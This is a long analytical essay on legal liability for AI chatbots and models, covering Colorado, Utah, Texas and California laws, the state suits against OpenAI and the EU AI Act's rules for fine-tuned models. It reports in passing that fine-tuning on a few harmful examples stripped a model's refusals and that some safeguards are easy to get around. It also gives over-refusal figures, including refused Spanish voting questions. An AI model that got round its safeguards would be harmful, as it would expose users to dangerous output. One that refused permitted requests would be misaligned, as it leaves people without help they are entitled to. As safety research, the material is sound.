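Colorado passed two laws of this kind in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarizes a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and covers public AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation. Operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect minors and have a protocol for suicidal users. They may not state that the output is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals.

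The other law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), took effect in August, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). It forbids wording in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs" that represents the system as providing psychotherapy or implies its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services. Including outputs is unusual, because a developer writes its advertisements but not each answer. If the assistant tells the woman "I'm your therapist now", the company may have broken the law despite its terms. The company could argue that the law forbids a person to "use" such wording and that nobody at the company did, but that reading would give the word "outputs" little effect.

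Colorado's HB 26-1195 exempts wellness tools, such as those for journaling, coaching and mood monitoring, if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and they clearly and conspicuously disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. A disclaimer therefore has legal value in Colorado only if the product also avoids diagnosis and treatment. Vermont's June 2026 law is stricter about who may offer mental health services. It bars companies from providing or advertising them, through AI or otherwise, unless a professional provides them or an exception for review-board approval applies.

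### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's other new AI law, which replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, gives much more weight to declared scope. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) recounts that lawmakers had postponed the 2024 act from February to June 2026 and that the developer xAI sued to block it on April 9. The US Justice Department filed its own complaint two weeks later. The 2024 act would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from the intended and contracted uses of high-risk systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement, signed on May 14, as focused on transparency and consumer rights.

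Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes a chatbot if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in such decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its output in them. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify for this exclusion if companies configure and govern them properly.

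The invented assistant doesn't yet qualify for the exclusion, because its policy forbids therapy but doesn't mention consequential decisions. That makes no difference to the woman's conversations, since nobody is deciding whether she gets a job or a loan. It would matter if an employer asked the same assistant to rank applicants.

The words "by a person" are also ambiguous. If they refer only to the developer, an employer could break the policy by ranking applicants with the assistant, then argue that the law doesn't cover the tool. The applicants would lose their rights to a notice and an explanation because the employer had ignored the policy. It makes more sense to count the employer as a person who intended the use, and the wording allows that.

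Developers of covered systems must give deployers a statement of intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, and known limitations. This duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or otherwise offered the system for consequential decisions, or knows that customers are using it for such decisions "in a manner consistent with the intended and contracted uses". Learning that customers are using the system for decisions those uses exclude creates no duty under this section.

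The statute limits liability in a similar way. In a discrimination suit under state law over such a decision, the developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The list doesn't include foreseeable uses, so a developer that excluded hiring everywhere would not be liable under this section if an employer used its assistant for hiring anyway, however predictable that was. But because the list is joined by "or", advertising a use is enough for the section to cover it. The fine print of the company in the EU example, which demonstrated its assistant on 200 CVs, would not protect it in Colorado either.

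The liability limit is generous, and it applies even if the developer documents its product poorly. The statute makes documentation a condition only for indemnities. It voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, but a developer can keep such a clause for uses outside its scope if it gave deployers the required documentation. Extending this condition to the liability limit would give developers a stronger reason to write honest scope statements.

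None of this would prevent the woman with depression from suing. The Colorado General Assembly left product liability and consumer protection law intact and stated that complying with the new statute is no defense to breaking another law.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may not start then. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a court order in xAI's case has stopped him for now. According to LawFuel, the order also covers the new statute. xAI has 28 days after the state completes its rules to ask for an injunction, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court decides on that request. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

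The draft rules could cover more casual uses of chatbots. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says they presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. But the draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. That seems a fair answer to the objection, since the employer has that evidence and the applicant doesn't.

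### Texas's intent test and California's bar on blaming the AI

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with certain aims, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The act does not make a developer liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

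The company behind the hypothetical assistant would probably be safe under this act even without its ban on therapy, because the state would have to prove a harmful aim. The ban is some evidence that the company's aim was harmless, while an internal plan to keep depressed users talking regardless of the effect on them would be evidence of a harmful aim. The act's protection for misuse by others applies only to claims under the act, so a Texan injured by the assistant could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

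Under California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company therefore couldn't argue that its model started providing therapy on its own initiative. AB 316 preserves other defenses, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI's misuse defense in *Raine* is one of these, so the law doesn't change most disputes about declared scope.

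### The same assistant under each law

| Law | What it looks at | Does it cover these conversations? | Effect of the ban on therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs | Very likely | None |
| Utah HB 452 | The supplier's claims, or a reasonable person's belief | Depends on the advertisements, the screen and the answers | Some, if users notice it |
| Colorado HB 26-1195 | Wording in advertising, interface and outputs | Yes, but the company breaks it only if the wording presents the assistant as therapy | Doesn't excuse an answer that claims to be therapy |
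| Colorado's chatbot law (from January 2027) | Whether it primarily simulates conversation | Probably | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Use in consequential decisions | No | None, because it forbids the wrong thing |
| Texas's AI law | The developer's aim | Only if the company aimed at a listed harm | Evidence of a harmless aim |
| California AB 316 | Defenses in a lawsuit over harm from AI | Yes, if she sues under California law | The company can still cite it |

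If the company deleted the ban and advertised help with depression, Utah's law would clearly apply, and the company would risk violating HB 26-1195 if the advertisement amounted to offering psychotherapy. Its position under California's SB 243 would not change, because that depends on what the assistant can do rather than what the developer says about it.

### True disclaimers and misleading impressions

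Deception law concerns what a company led its customers to believe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, and many states interpret their own laws in line with its approach. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. A company can violate this standard without intending to deceive anyone.

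A company can be liable for creating a misleading overall impression even if every sentence it wrote is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the defendants had mailed checks, typically for $3.50, to millions of people and businesses. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed a check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 recipients deposited the checks, and fewer than 1% of those recipients ever logged on. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

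A sentence in an assistant's terms is like the text on the back of that check. If the advertisements led the woman to believe that the assistant could treat depression, the ban on therapy wouldn't correct that belief, because she would probably never read the ban. The FTC also maintains that a company may break the law by attracting a customer with a misleading claim, even if it tells her the truth before she buys.

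A clear statement beside a marketing claim can change the impression the claim gives. The law also allows puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody would rely on. "Someone to talk to at 2 a.m." is close to puffery, while "clinically proven to relieve depression" is a factual claim that needs evidence. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

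In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

### Nine states against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. In the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and public nuisance law, and seeks to hold OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. The complaint begins by disputing OpenAI's page for parents.

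Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and able to do nearly anything. The state's examples include advertisements about running a 2,000-acre farm, diagnosing mechanical problems and making self-care plans, and social media posts about managing one's health care. It says these advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

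OpenAI could call Altman's line puffery and point to the label in ChatGPT warning that it can make mistakes. The label is a better disclaimer than a clause in the terms because users see it. But it is general, and users see it only after they have come to the product through the advertisement. The posts about health care are probably Florida's better examples, since they promote a specific use that the terms restrict.

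Some of the state's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The complaint cites an international study of news questions, in which about 45% of chatb answers had problems, to show that ChatGPT is unreliable. That figure isn't ChatGPT's error rate, because it combines results from several companies' assistants, and the most common serious problem was poor sourcing.

The claims about age concern a different part of OpenAI's declared scope, the requirement in its terms that users be at least 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of younger children in the state use ChatGPT. The state makes all the allegations in its complaint, except those about public statements, "upon information and belief", so it will still have to prove that number.

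Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are closer to one shared argument than to eight separate investigations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks.

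According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a false appearance of safety. This reverses the usual role of a declared scope. In a product liability case, OpenAI can cite its age rule to argue that a child misused ChatGPT. In a deception case, the rating is itself a claim that parents may have relied on, and they could reasonably take it to mean that the app is suitable for a 13-year-old. Making the rating more visible warns younger children more effectively, but OpenAI then has to do more to justify it for teenagers.

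OpenAI has some substantial defenses. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began using software to estimate users' ages in early 2026, so it now has measures to back up its age rules. It can also argue that promising to work on safety doesn't guarantee that nobody will be harmed. These points help less with earlier conduct, and the states also allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. If OpenAI's own tests showed this weakness while it was reassuring parents, the states would have a much stronger case than they could build from advertisements alone.

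### Practicing law or medicine without a license

States forbid people to practice law or medicine without a license, and some plaintiffs argue that a chatbot's developer has done so. The parents of Bowen Wan, who died after tapering her epilepsy drug, allege unlicensed practice of medicine. In March 2026, the US arm of the insurer Nippon Life alleged unlicensed practice of law in a federal suit against OpenAI in Illinois.

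Nippon had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to doubt her lawyer's advice and helped her try to reopen the case with many court filings, which Nippon had to pay lawyers to answer. Its claims include interference with the settlement contract, abuse of the court process and unlicensed practice of law. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

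OpenAI's terms could help it show that it never held ChatGPT out as a lawyer. But its October 2025 rule against tailored advice can't count against Dela Torre for earlier conversations, and Nippon never agreed to the terms. If ChatGPT regularly drafts the filings that the rule seems to forbid, Nippon can also cite the rule as proof that OpenAI recognized the risk.

OpenAI has better arguments that don't depend on its terms. Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, she chose what to file, and the court could have penalized her for abusive filings. Making OpenAI pay her opponent's legal bills could also discourage it from helping people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer. Nippon does at least allege a specific financial loss. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's unlicensed-practice suit against DoNotPay because the firm hadn't shown that the service injured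 it.

Courts have sometimes judged legal software by what it does rather than what its seller calls it. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a web program for preparing bankruptcy papers had practiced law without a license under California law. The program chose which legal exemptions customers should claim and where to put their information on the forms. The seller had also advertised its legal expertise. A model that chooses legal arguments for a particular person does something similar, although ChatGPT, unlike the bankruptcy program, has many purposes.

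Disclaimers carry much more legal weight in Texas. In 1999 a federal judge there ruled that selling the program Quicken Family Lawyer was unlicensed practice of law. The legislature then exempted software from the definition of practicing law if it clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and the appeals court set the ruling aside. A developer that displays such a statement prominently has a real defense in Texas to a charge of unlicensed practice, though lawmakers wrote the rule for programs that filled in forms.

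Utah's HB 452 gave suppliers of mental health chatbots a defense to some charges of unlicensed therapy if they adopt and follow a detailed written policy. The policy must state the chatbot's intended purposes, abilities and limits, and describe how the supplier tests for risks and involves licensed therapists in development. The company in the invented example couldn't meet those requirements with its ban on therapy alone.

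## Dividing responsibility with companies that extend the model

Companies often offer the public chatbots built on models that another company trained, so an injured person may have two companies to blame. Suppose a company in Nairobi fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout on Swahili conversations, which Meta permits even though Swahili isn't one of the model's supported languages. The company sells the result as a health service in Kenya, Belgium and California. A customer asks how far she can raise her dose of a blood thinner. The service answers with a dangerous dose instead of referring her to a doctor, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

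The company that extended the model chose the language, the subject and the customers, while Meta chose the original training text and safety training. Meta may also be the only one that knows how well its model refuses harmful requests in Swahili. The EU AI Act divides duties between the two companies mainly by role and computing power, while responsibility under liability law depends on the source of the defect.

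### Taking over a system under Article 25

Under the Act, the Nairobi company is the provider of its service from the start because it sells the service in Belgium under its own name. Article 25 mostly covers companies that instead take over a system somebody else has already put on the market. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as amended in 2026, lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system: putting one's own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

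Neither a new language nor general health advice makes a system high-risk. But if the company had bought a finished assistant and sold it to a Brussels hospital for triaging emergency patients, it would become the provider, because that purpose is high-risk. The assistant's original provider would lose that status for the hospital's version, but would still have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the company targeted access for testing.

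The original provider can avoid all of these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption seems reasonable for documentation and access, which cost money to provide and may expose trade secrets. It is harder to defend for known failures, which a provider could disclose in a short email. For example, a provider that knew its assistant missed strokes described in Swahili would have no duty under Article 25 to tell the company extending it, though failure-to-warn law might still require a warning.

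Article 25 has a separate rule for companies that supply a model used in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they rule out high-risk use. Read literally, this would require Meta to have such an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded copy of Llama, including companies Meta doesn't know about. Meta's license is a written agreement, but it supplies the model "as is". The AI Office has time to clarify this before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

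### The documentation that Article 53 requires

Since the health service isn't high-risk, the company has to rely on Article 53, which covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can be part of, its acceptable-use policies and some information about its training data.

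The minimum doesn't include safety results by language. Providers must record their evaluation results, but in separate documentation that only the authorities can request. The company could argue that unreliable refusals in Swahili are a limitation of the model, so the general duty covers them anyway. That seems the better reading, but it helps only if Meta has tested Swahili, and Article 53 doesn't clearly require testing in any particular language.

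Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give user thresholds as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a license. Meta's license for Llama 4 requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to request separate permission. Meta is therefore probably not exempt, though it may have until August 2027 to comply for Llama 4, the deadline for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

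Alibaba's Qwen models under Apache 2.0 are much more likely to qualify for the exemption. The Nairobi company might therefore be entitled to less information if it chose the more freely licensed model. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are already transparent, because their weights and architecture are public. But someone would still have to test the model to find out how often it refuses requests in Swahili.

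Companies that have built a system on someone else's model can now complain to the European Commission if they don't get the information they are owed. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened in July.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Nairobi company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

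Scout's original training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six per active parameter per token, so the threshold of one third is about 1.4 × 10²⁴. Suppose the company fine-tunes Scout on 20,000 Swahili conversations of about 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. The table compares this project and some larger ones with the threshold.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Operations | Share of original training |
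|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens (the company's conversations) | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000025% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 × 10²⁰ | 0.0025% |
| 100 billion tokens | 1 × 10²² | 0.25% |
| 13.3 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

The company would need more than a million times as much text to reach a third, and nobody has collected 13 trillion tokens of Swahili.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk, which would take about 330 billion tokens on Scout, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties generally cover only the modification, so a company that crossed the threshold would have to document its own training data but not Meta's. If the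 model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the model has learned. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of its refusals. Harmless training in a new language can also weaken refusals. The Nairobi company could therefore make the model much more dangerous with a few ten-millionths of the original computing power.

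This leaves neither Meta nor the company with a clear duty under the Act to check whether the Swahili version is safe for patients. Meta is responsible for Llama 4 as it released it and doesn't have to document the Swahili version. The company counts as the provider of a service that isn't high-risk, not as the provider of the modified model, so it mainly has to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests ways for developers and licensees to allocate responsibility by contract, but the customer wouldn't be a party to that contract.

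### When a developer excludes the European market

A developer can shed more responsibility by excluding a territory than by excluding a language. Suppose a developer supplies a model to the Nairobi company outside the EU, and the company builds it into a service it sells in Belgium. The European Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market and the developer as its provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, the Nairobi company becomes the provider.

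That would be a heavy burden, because the company's duties would extend beyond its own 20,000 conversations. It would need a summary of the training data for the whole model and a copyright policy, though it had no part in assembling the original text. A small company couldn't honestly produce that summary without the developer's help. In practice it would have to choose another model or stay out of Europe, which may be what the developer wanted.

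Meta's EU restriction on Llama 4 probably doesn't meet this test, because it still lets companies based elsewhere sell Europeans products that contain the model. Meta would therefore probably remain the provider of the model inside the Nairobi company's service.

### Suppliers of parts in US law

If the customer lives in California, her lawyers will look at the law on components. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a company that supplies a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The rule applies to a model only if the model is a product, which is still in dispute.

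Makers of industrial materials have used this rule successfully. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, sold jaw implants containing Teflon from DuPont. Chewing broke up the material, and the fragments damaged patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. In *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), the Eighth Circuit appeals court ruled for DuPont, which had supplied a material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants. DuPont had also told Vitek's founder that it made Teflon for industrial purposes and had not studied its long-term effects in the body.

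Meta could compare itself to DuPont, since it also supplies a general-purpose material with a written statement of its limits. But Meta suggested fine-tuning Llama 4 for other languages, while DuPont never suggested using Teflon in jaw implants. Teflon's problem also came from being put under load in a joint, whereas if Llama 4 already gave dangerous dosing advice in Swahili at release, the weakness was in the model before the Nairobi company modified it.

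Experts can test whether fine-tuning caused a dangerous answer by sending the customer's message to both the original and fine-tuned models many times, because a model's answers vary. If the original gives a dangerous dose in 60 of 100 attempts and the fine-tuned model does in 65, fine-tuning made little difference, and the customer has a good argument that the original model was a defective component. If the original does so in only 2 attempts and the fine-tuned model still does in 65, the company's work is the more likely cause. The experts should also run the tests with the service's system prompt and filters, since a bad instruction from the company could produce the same answer.

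Meta would be hard to hold liable under the rule on participation. Under the Restatement's comments, giving technical advice about a part does not by itself count as participation, so publishing guides to fine-tuning wouldn't count. Sending engineers to Nairobi to choose the Swahili training examples and design the health service might count.

A supplier normally has no duty to warn an expert buyer about the dangers of combining its part with others. But the comments note that courts had not decided whether a supplier must warn a buyer who lacks expertise and doesn't know the risk, when the supplier knows both the risk and the buyer's ignorance. If Meta had found that its model's refusals were weak in Swahili and knew that small companies were building health services in the language, a court that recognized such a duty could apply it to Meta.

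A customer in Brussels would find it easier to start a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, if it applied. The makers of the product and of a defective component can both be liable for the full loss, and she may choose which to pursue. That protects her if the Nairobi company goes bankrupt, as Vitek did. Meta could still escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the service or from the company's instructions.

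### What the developer can see, change and withdraw

The Nairobi company could have used a hosted model instead of downloading one. Developers usually offer hosted models through their own apps and through an API, which other companies' software can call. A developer has much more control over either than over downloaded weights.

| | Downloaded weights | Developer interface | Developer's own app |
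|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | Only what others publish or report | Often, within privacy and contract limits | Usually, within privacy limits |
| Changing the model | Only for future downloads | Yes | Yes |
| Adding search, notices and standing instructions | Left to the company | Mostly left to the company | Done by the developer |
| Stopping a harmful use | Can end the license but not the use | Can close the account | Can close the account |
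| Rerunning the old version after an injury | Anyone with a copy | Only while the developer offers it | Rarely possible for outsiders |

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) illustrates what a developer can see when it hosts its own model. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations in its Claude app concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. A developer that can detect something this rare could also count Swahili conversations about medicine.

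Control also affects who counts as the modifier under EU rules. Companies can often fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's interface while the developer keeps the weights. The European Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. A developer that ran the Swahili fine-tuning on its own servers would therefore find it harder to treat the result as someone else's model.

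After releasing open weights, a developer can still publish a warning or a better version, but it can't make anyone install the new version. The one advantage for an injured customer is that the evidence survives, so her experts can test exactly the same weights years later without asking the developer.

### Safeguards that stay in the app

Even a hosted model may reach other companies without all of its safeguards, as a dispute over the 2026 US midterm elections showed. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI services, which Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and by late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

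In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusing is better than giving a wrong deadline, but Spanish-speaking voters who get a refusal still have to look elsewhere.

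NPR reported in November that, according to Anthropic, some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version, so the interface may explain little of Claude's error rate. It is still plausible that some safeguards don't operate through the developer interface. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in the Claude app that directs voters to a nonpartisan information service, and instructions on political neutrality that apply to every conversation in the app. When web search is not enabled, Claude also has to rely on training data that may predate a change in the voting rules.

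The difference predates 2026. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that companies gave a similar explanation for an earlier test during the 2024 campaign. Anthropic said then that it would bring election safeguards to its chatbot first and hoped to improve the controls in the developer interface later.

Anthropic's explanation is a fair criticism of a test presented as measuring what app users see. It is a weaker defense if a local newspaper's chatbot, built on Claude through the developer interface, gives a voter the wrong deadline. The newspaper is responsible for checking its own product, but it can't replace a safeguard that it doesn't know is missing. The Nairobi company would have the same problem if a developer's published safety results came from an app with filters that the company hadn't received.

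### What a fair transfer requires

The best argument for making the Nairobi company responsible is that it knows which drugs are common in Kenya, that its customers ask about medicines, and whether a nurse can take over a conversation. It also chose to sell health advice and earns money from it. Meta can't foresee every such service, and if it had to answer for all of them, it might stop releasing weights that other companies use well.

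Being small doesn't entirely excuse the company either. If a Swahili-speaking nurse needs two minutes to grade an answer, 400 answers take about 13 hours, which a business selling health advice can afford. This test would reveal a common failure but could miss a rare one, since a model that passes all 400 could still fail about 0.7% of the time. The company also can't repeat Meta's safety training, and it may not know which weaknesses to look for.

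Meta may already know its model's weaknesses outside the supported scope, or could find them at much lower cost than thousands of companies testing separately. Its license still makes a company that extends the model pay for claims, including claims over a weakness only Meta knew about. That would be easier to accept if Meta had given the company enough information to judge the risk before the company launched its product.

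For the blood thinner case, that information would start with Meta's safety results in Swahili, including the number of requests, the unsafe answers, and who graded them. If Meta hadn't tested Swahili, it would have to say so. The company extending the model would also need to know which languages the safety training and filters covered, and which safeguards were active during the published tests but are missing from the download. Meta should disclose specific failures it has found, such as giving doses of prescription drugs without referring people to a doctor. It could describe failures involving weapons more generally, because the details would help attackers.

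The company also needs the test requests, or a comparable set, because results for the original model may no longer hold after fine-tuning. It needs to hear about weaknesses discovered later, too. Meta doesn't know everyone who has a copy, but it could post corrections where people download the model and email them to anyone who signs up.

If Meta disclosed a 12% unsafe response rate in Swahili and the company launched without a filter or its own test, the company should bear most or all of the loss when the two divide it. If Meta's model card lists Swahili only as unsupported, the company has reason to be careful but can't tell whether the risk is clumsy grammar or advice to take a fatal dose. Meta should then bear a larger share, particularly for a weakness it knew about or could have found with a few hundred requests. A hobbyist who releases a fine-tuned model for free has a better excuse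 than Meta for writing "not tested" and leaving the rest to others.

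## Choosing whether to support, restrict or warn

A developer that finds its model giving unsafe answers in an unsupported language can extend its safety training to the language, filter the answers, block the language, warn people, or leave the model as it is and record why. A company that builds on the model has most of the same choices. Some of these options protect people from dangerous answers but leave others with no answer.

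Suppose a developer hosts an assistant that has 200,000 conversations in Swahili in one month, 2,000 of which contain a harmful request. Tests like those described earlier suggest that the model answers 12% of such requests unsafely in Swahili, against 1% in English. That means 240 unsafe answers, compared with 20 at the English rate. The other 198,000 conversations are about ordinary matters such as homework and job applications.

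### Extending safety training

Safety training changes the model itself, usually in two steps. The developer first fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The developer then trains it to prefer the better of two answers to the same request, often using direct preference optimization.

Examples of harmful requests in small languages are hard to get, partly because models often refuse to translate them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the researchers got around this by cutting the dangerous words out of an English request, translating the harmless remainder, and filling the gap in the new language with either a harmful or a harmless term. A question about making something at home, for example, could end with either a nerve agent or mango chutney. They built a set covering 44 languages from 2,500 English requests and used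 it to train some small open models.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | Refusals of matching harmless requests (%) | Score on a school mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

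If the hypothetical developer's model improved as much as Llama 3.1 8B did, it would give about 30 unsafe answers instead of 240. Unsafe answers fell nearly as much in languages missing from the training set as in those it included, so a developer may not need separate data for every language.

The loss in mathematics is serious because it could affect every user of the model, including those who write in English. The researchers suspect that their general training data and aggressive fine-tuning caused it, and a developer that mixed the safety examples into its main training might lose much less. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained Llama models on refusals in 12 European languages and found that scores on a knowledge test barely changed, but they didn't test mathematics.

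They also compared this with training in English alone, starting from versions of the models whose refusals had been removed. In six of the smaller languages, such as Slovenian and Latvian, the 70B model answered 9.1% of harmful requests unsafely after English-only training, against 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. The 8B model did better with English-only training, at 3.3% against 6.0%, but it also replied in the user's language much less often, and a refusal protects users less if they can't read it. The comparison also isn't quite fair to English-only training, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples.

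Training can also make the model refuse too much, and one test may not reveal it. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed on the harmless requests in the table, but on another set, OR-Bench, its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers think about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests are harmful, which explains some refusals but not the large increase. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also reports that a model that looks well balanced on one benchmark may refuse far too often on another. A developer should therefore also count refusals in a sample of its real Swahili conversations.

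### Adding a filter

A filter is quicker to add because it doesn't change the model. Suppose a filter stops 70% of the unsafe answers in Swahili and wrongly blocks 3% of ordinary conversations. It leaves 72 unsafe answers and blocks 5,940 ordinary conversations, about 35 for every unsafe answer it stops. The ratio is high because unsafe answers are rare, so even a small error rate blocks many more ordinary conversations.

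The 70% is an assumption, and measured rates differ widely. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small filter that its developers tested on 29,053 responses in 17 languages, 16.6% of them unsafe. It caught about 93% of the unsafe responses, missing 360, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones, or 1,482. At those rates, the Swahili service would have only 18 unsafe answers left but would block about 12,100 ordinary conversations. The developers had used the filter's failures on this test to generate more training data, so it would probably catch less elsewhere. Its false alarm rate might be lower on everyday conversations, which are usually easier to judge than test material.

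*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on much harder cases, mostly in widely spoken languages. The researchers took rules from national AI regulations and policies and generated responses close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Qwen3Guard 8B, a filter that did fairly well on an established multilingual test, caught 3% of the forbidden responses. The best filter, which the researchers built, caught 49%. General filters weren't designed to enforce these rules, so the 3% result is weak evidence of how they perform on ordinary traffic. But a developer that has tested a filter only on blatant harm shouldn't assume it will catch 70% of subtle harm.

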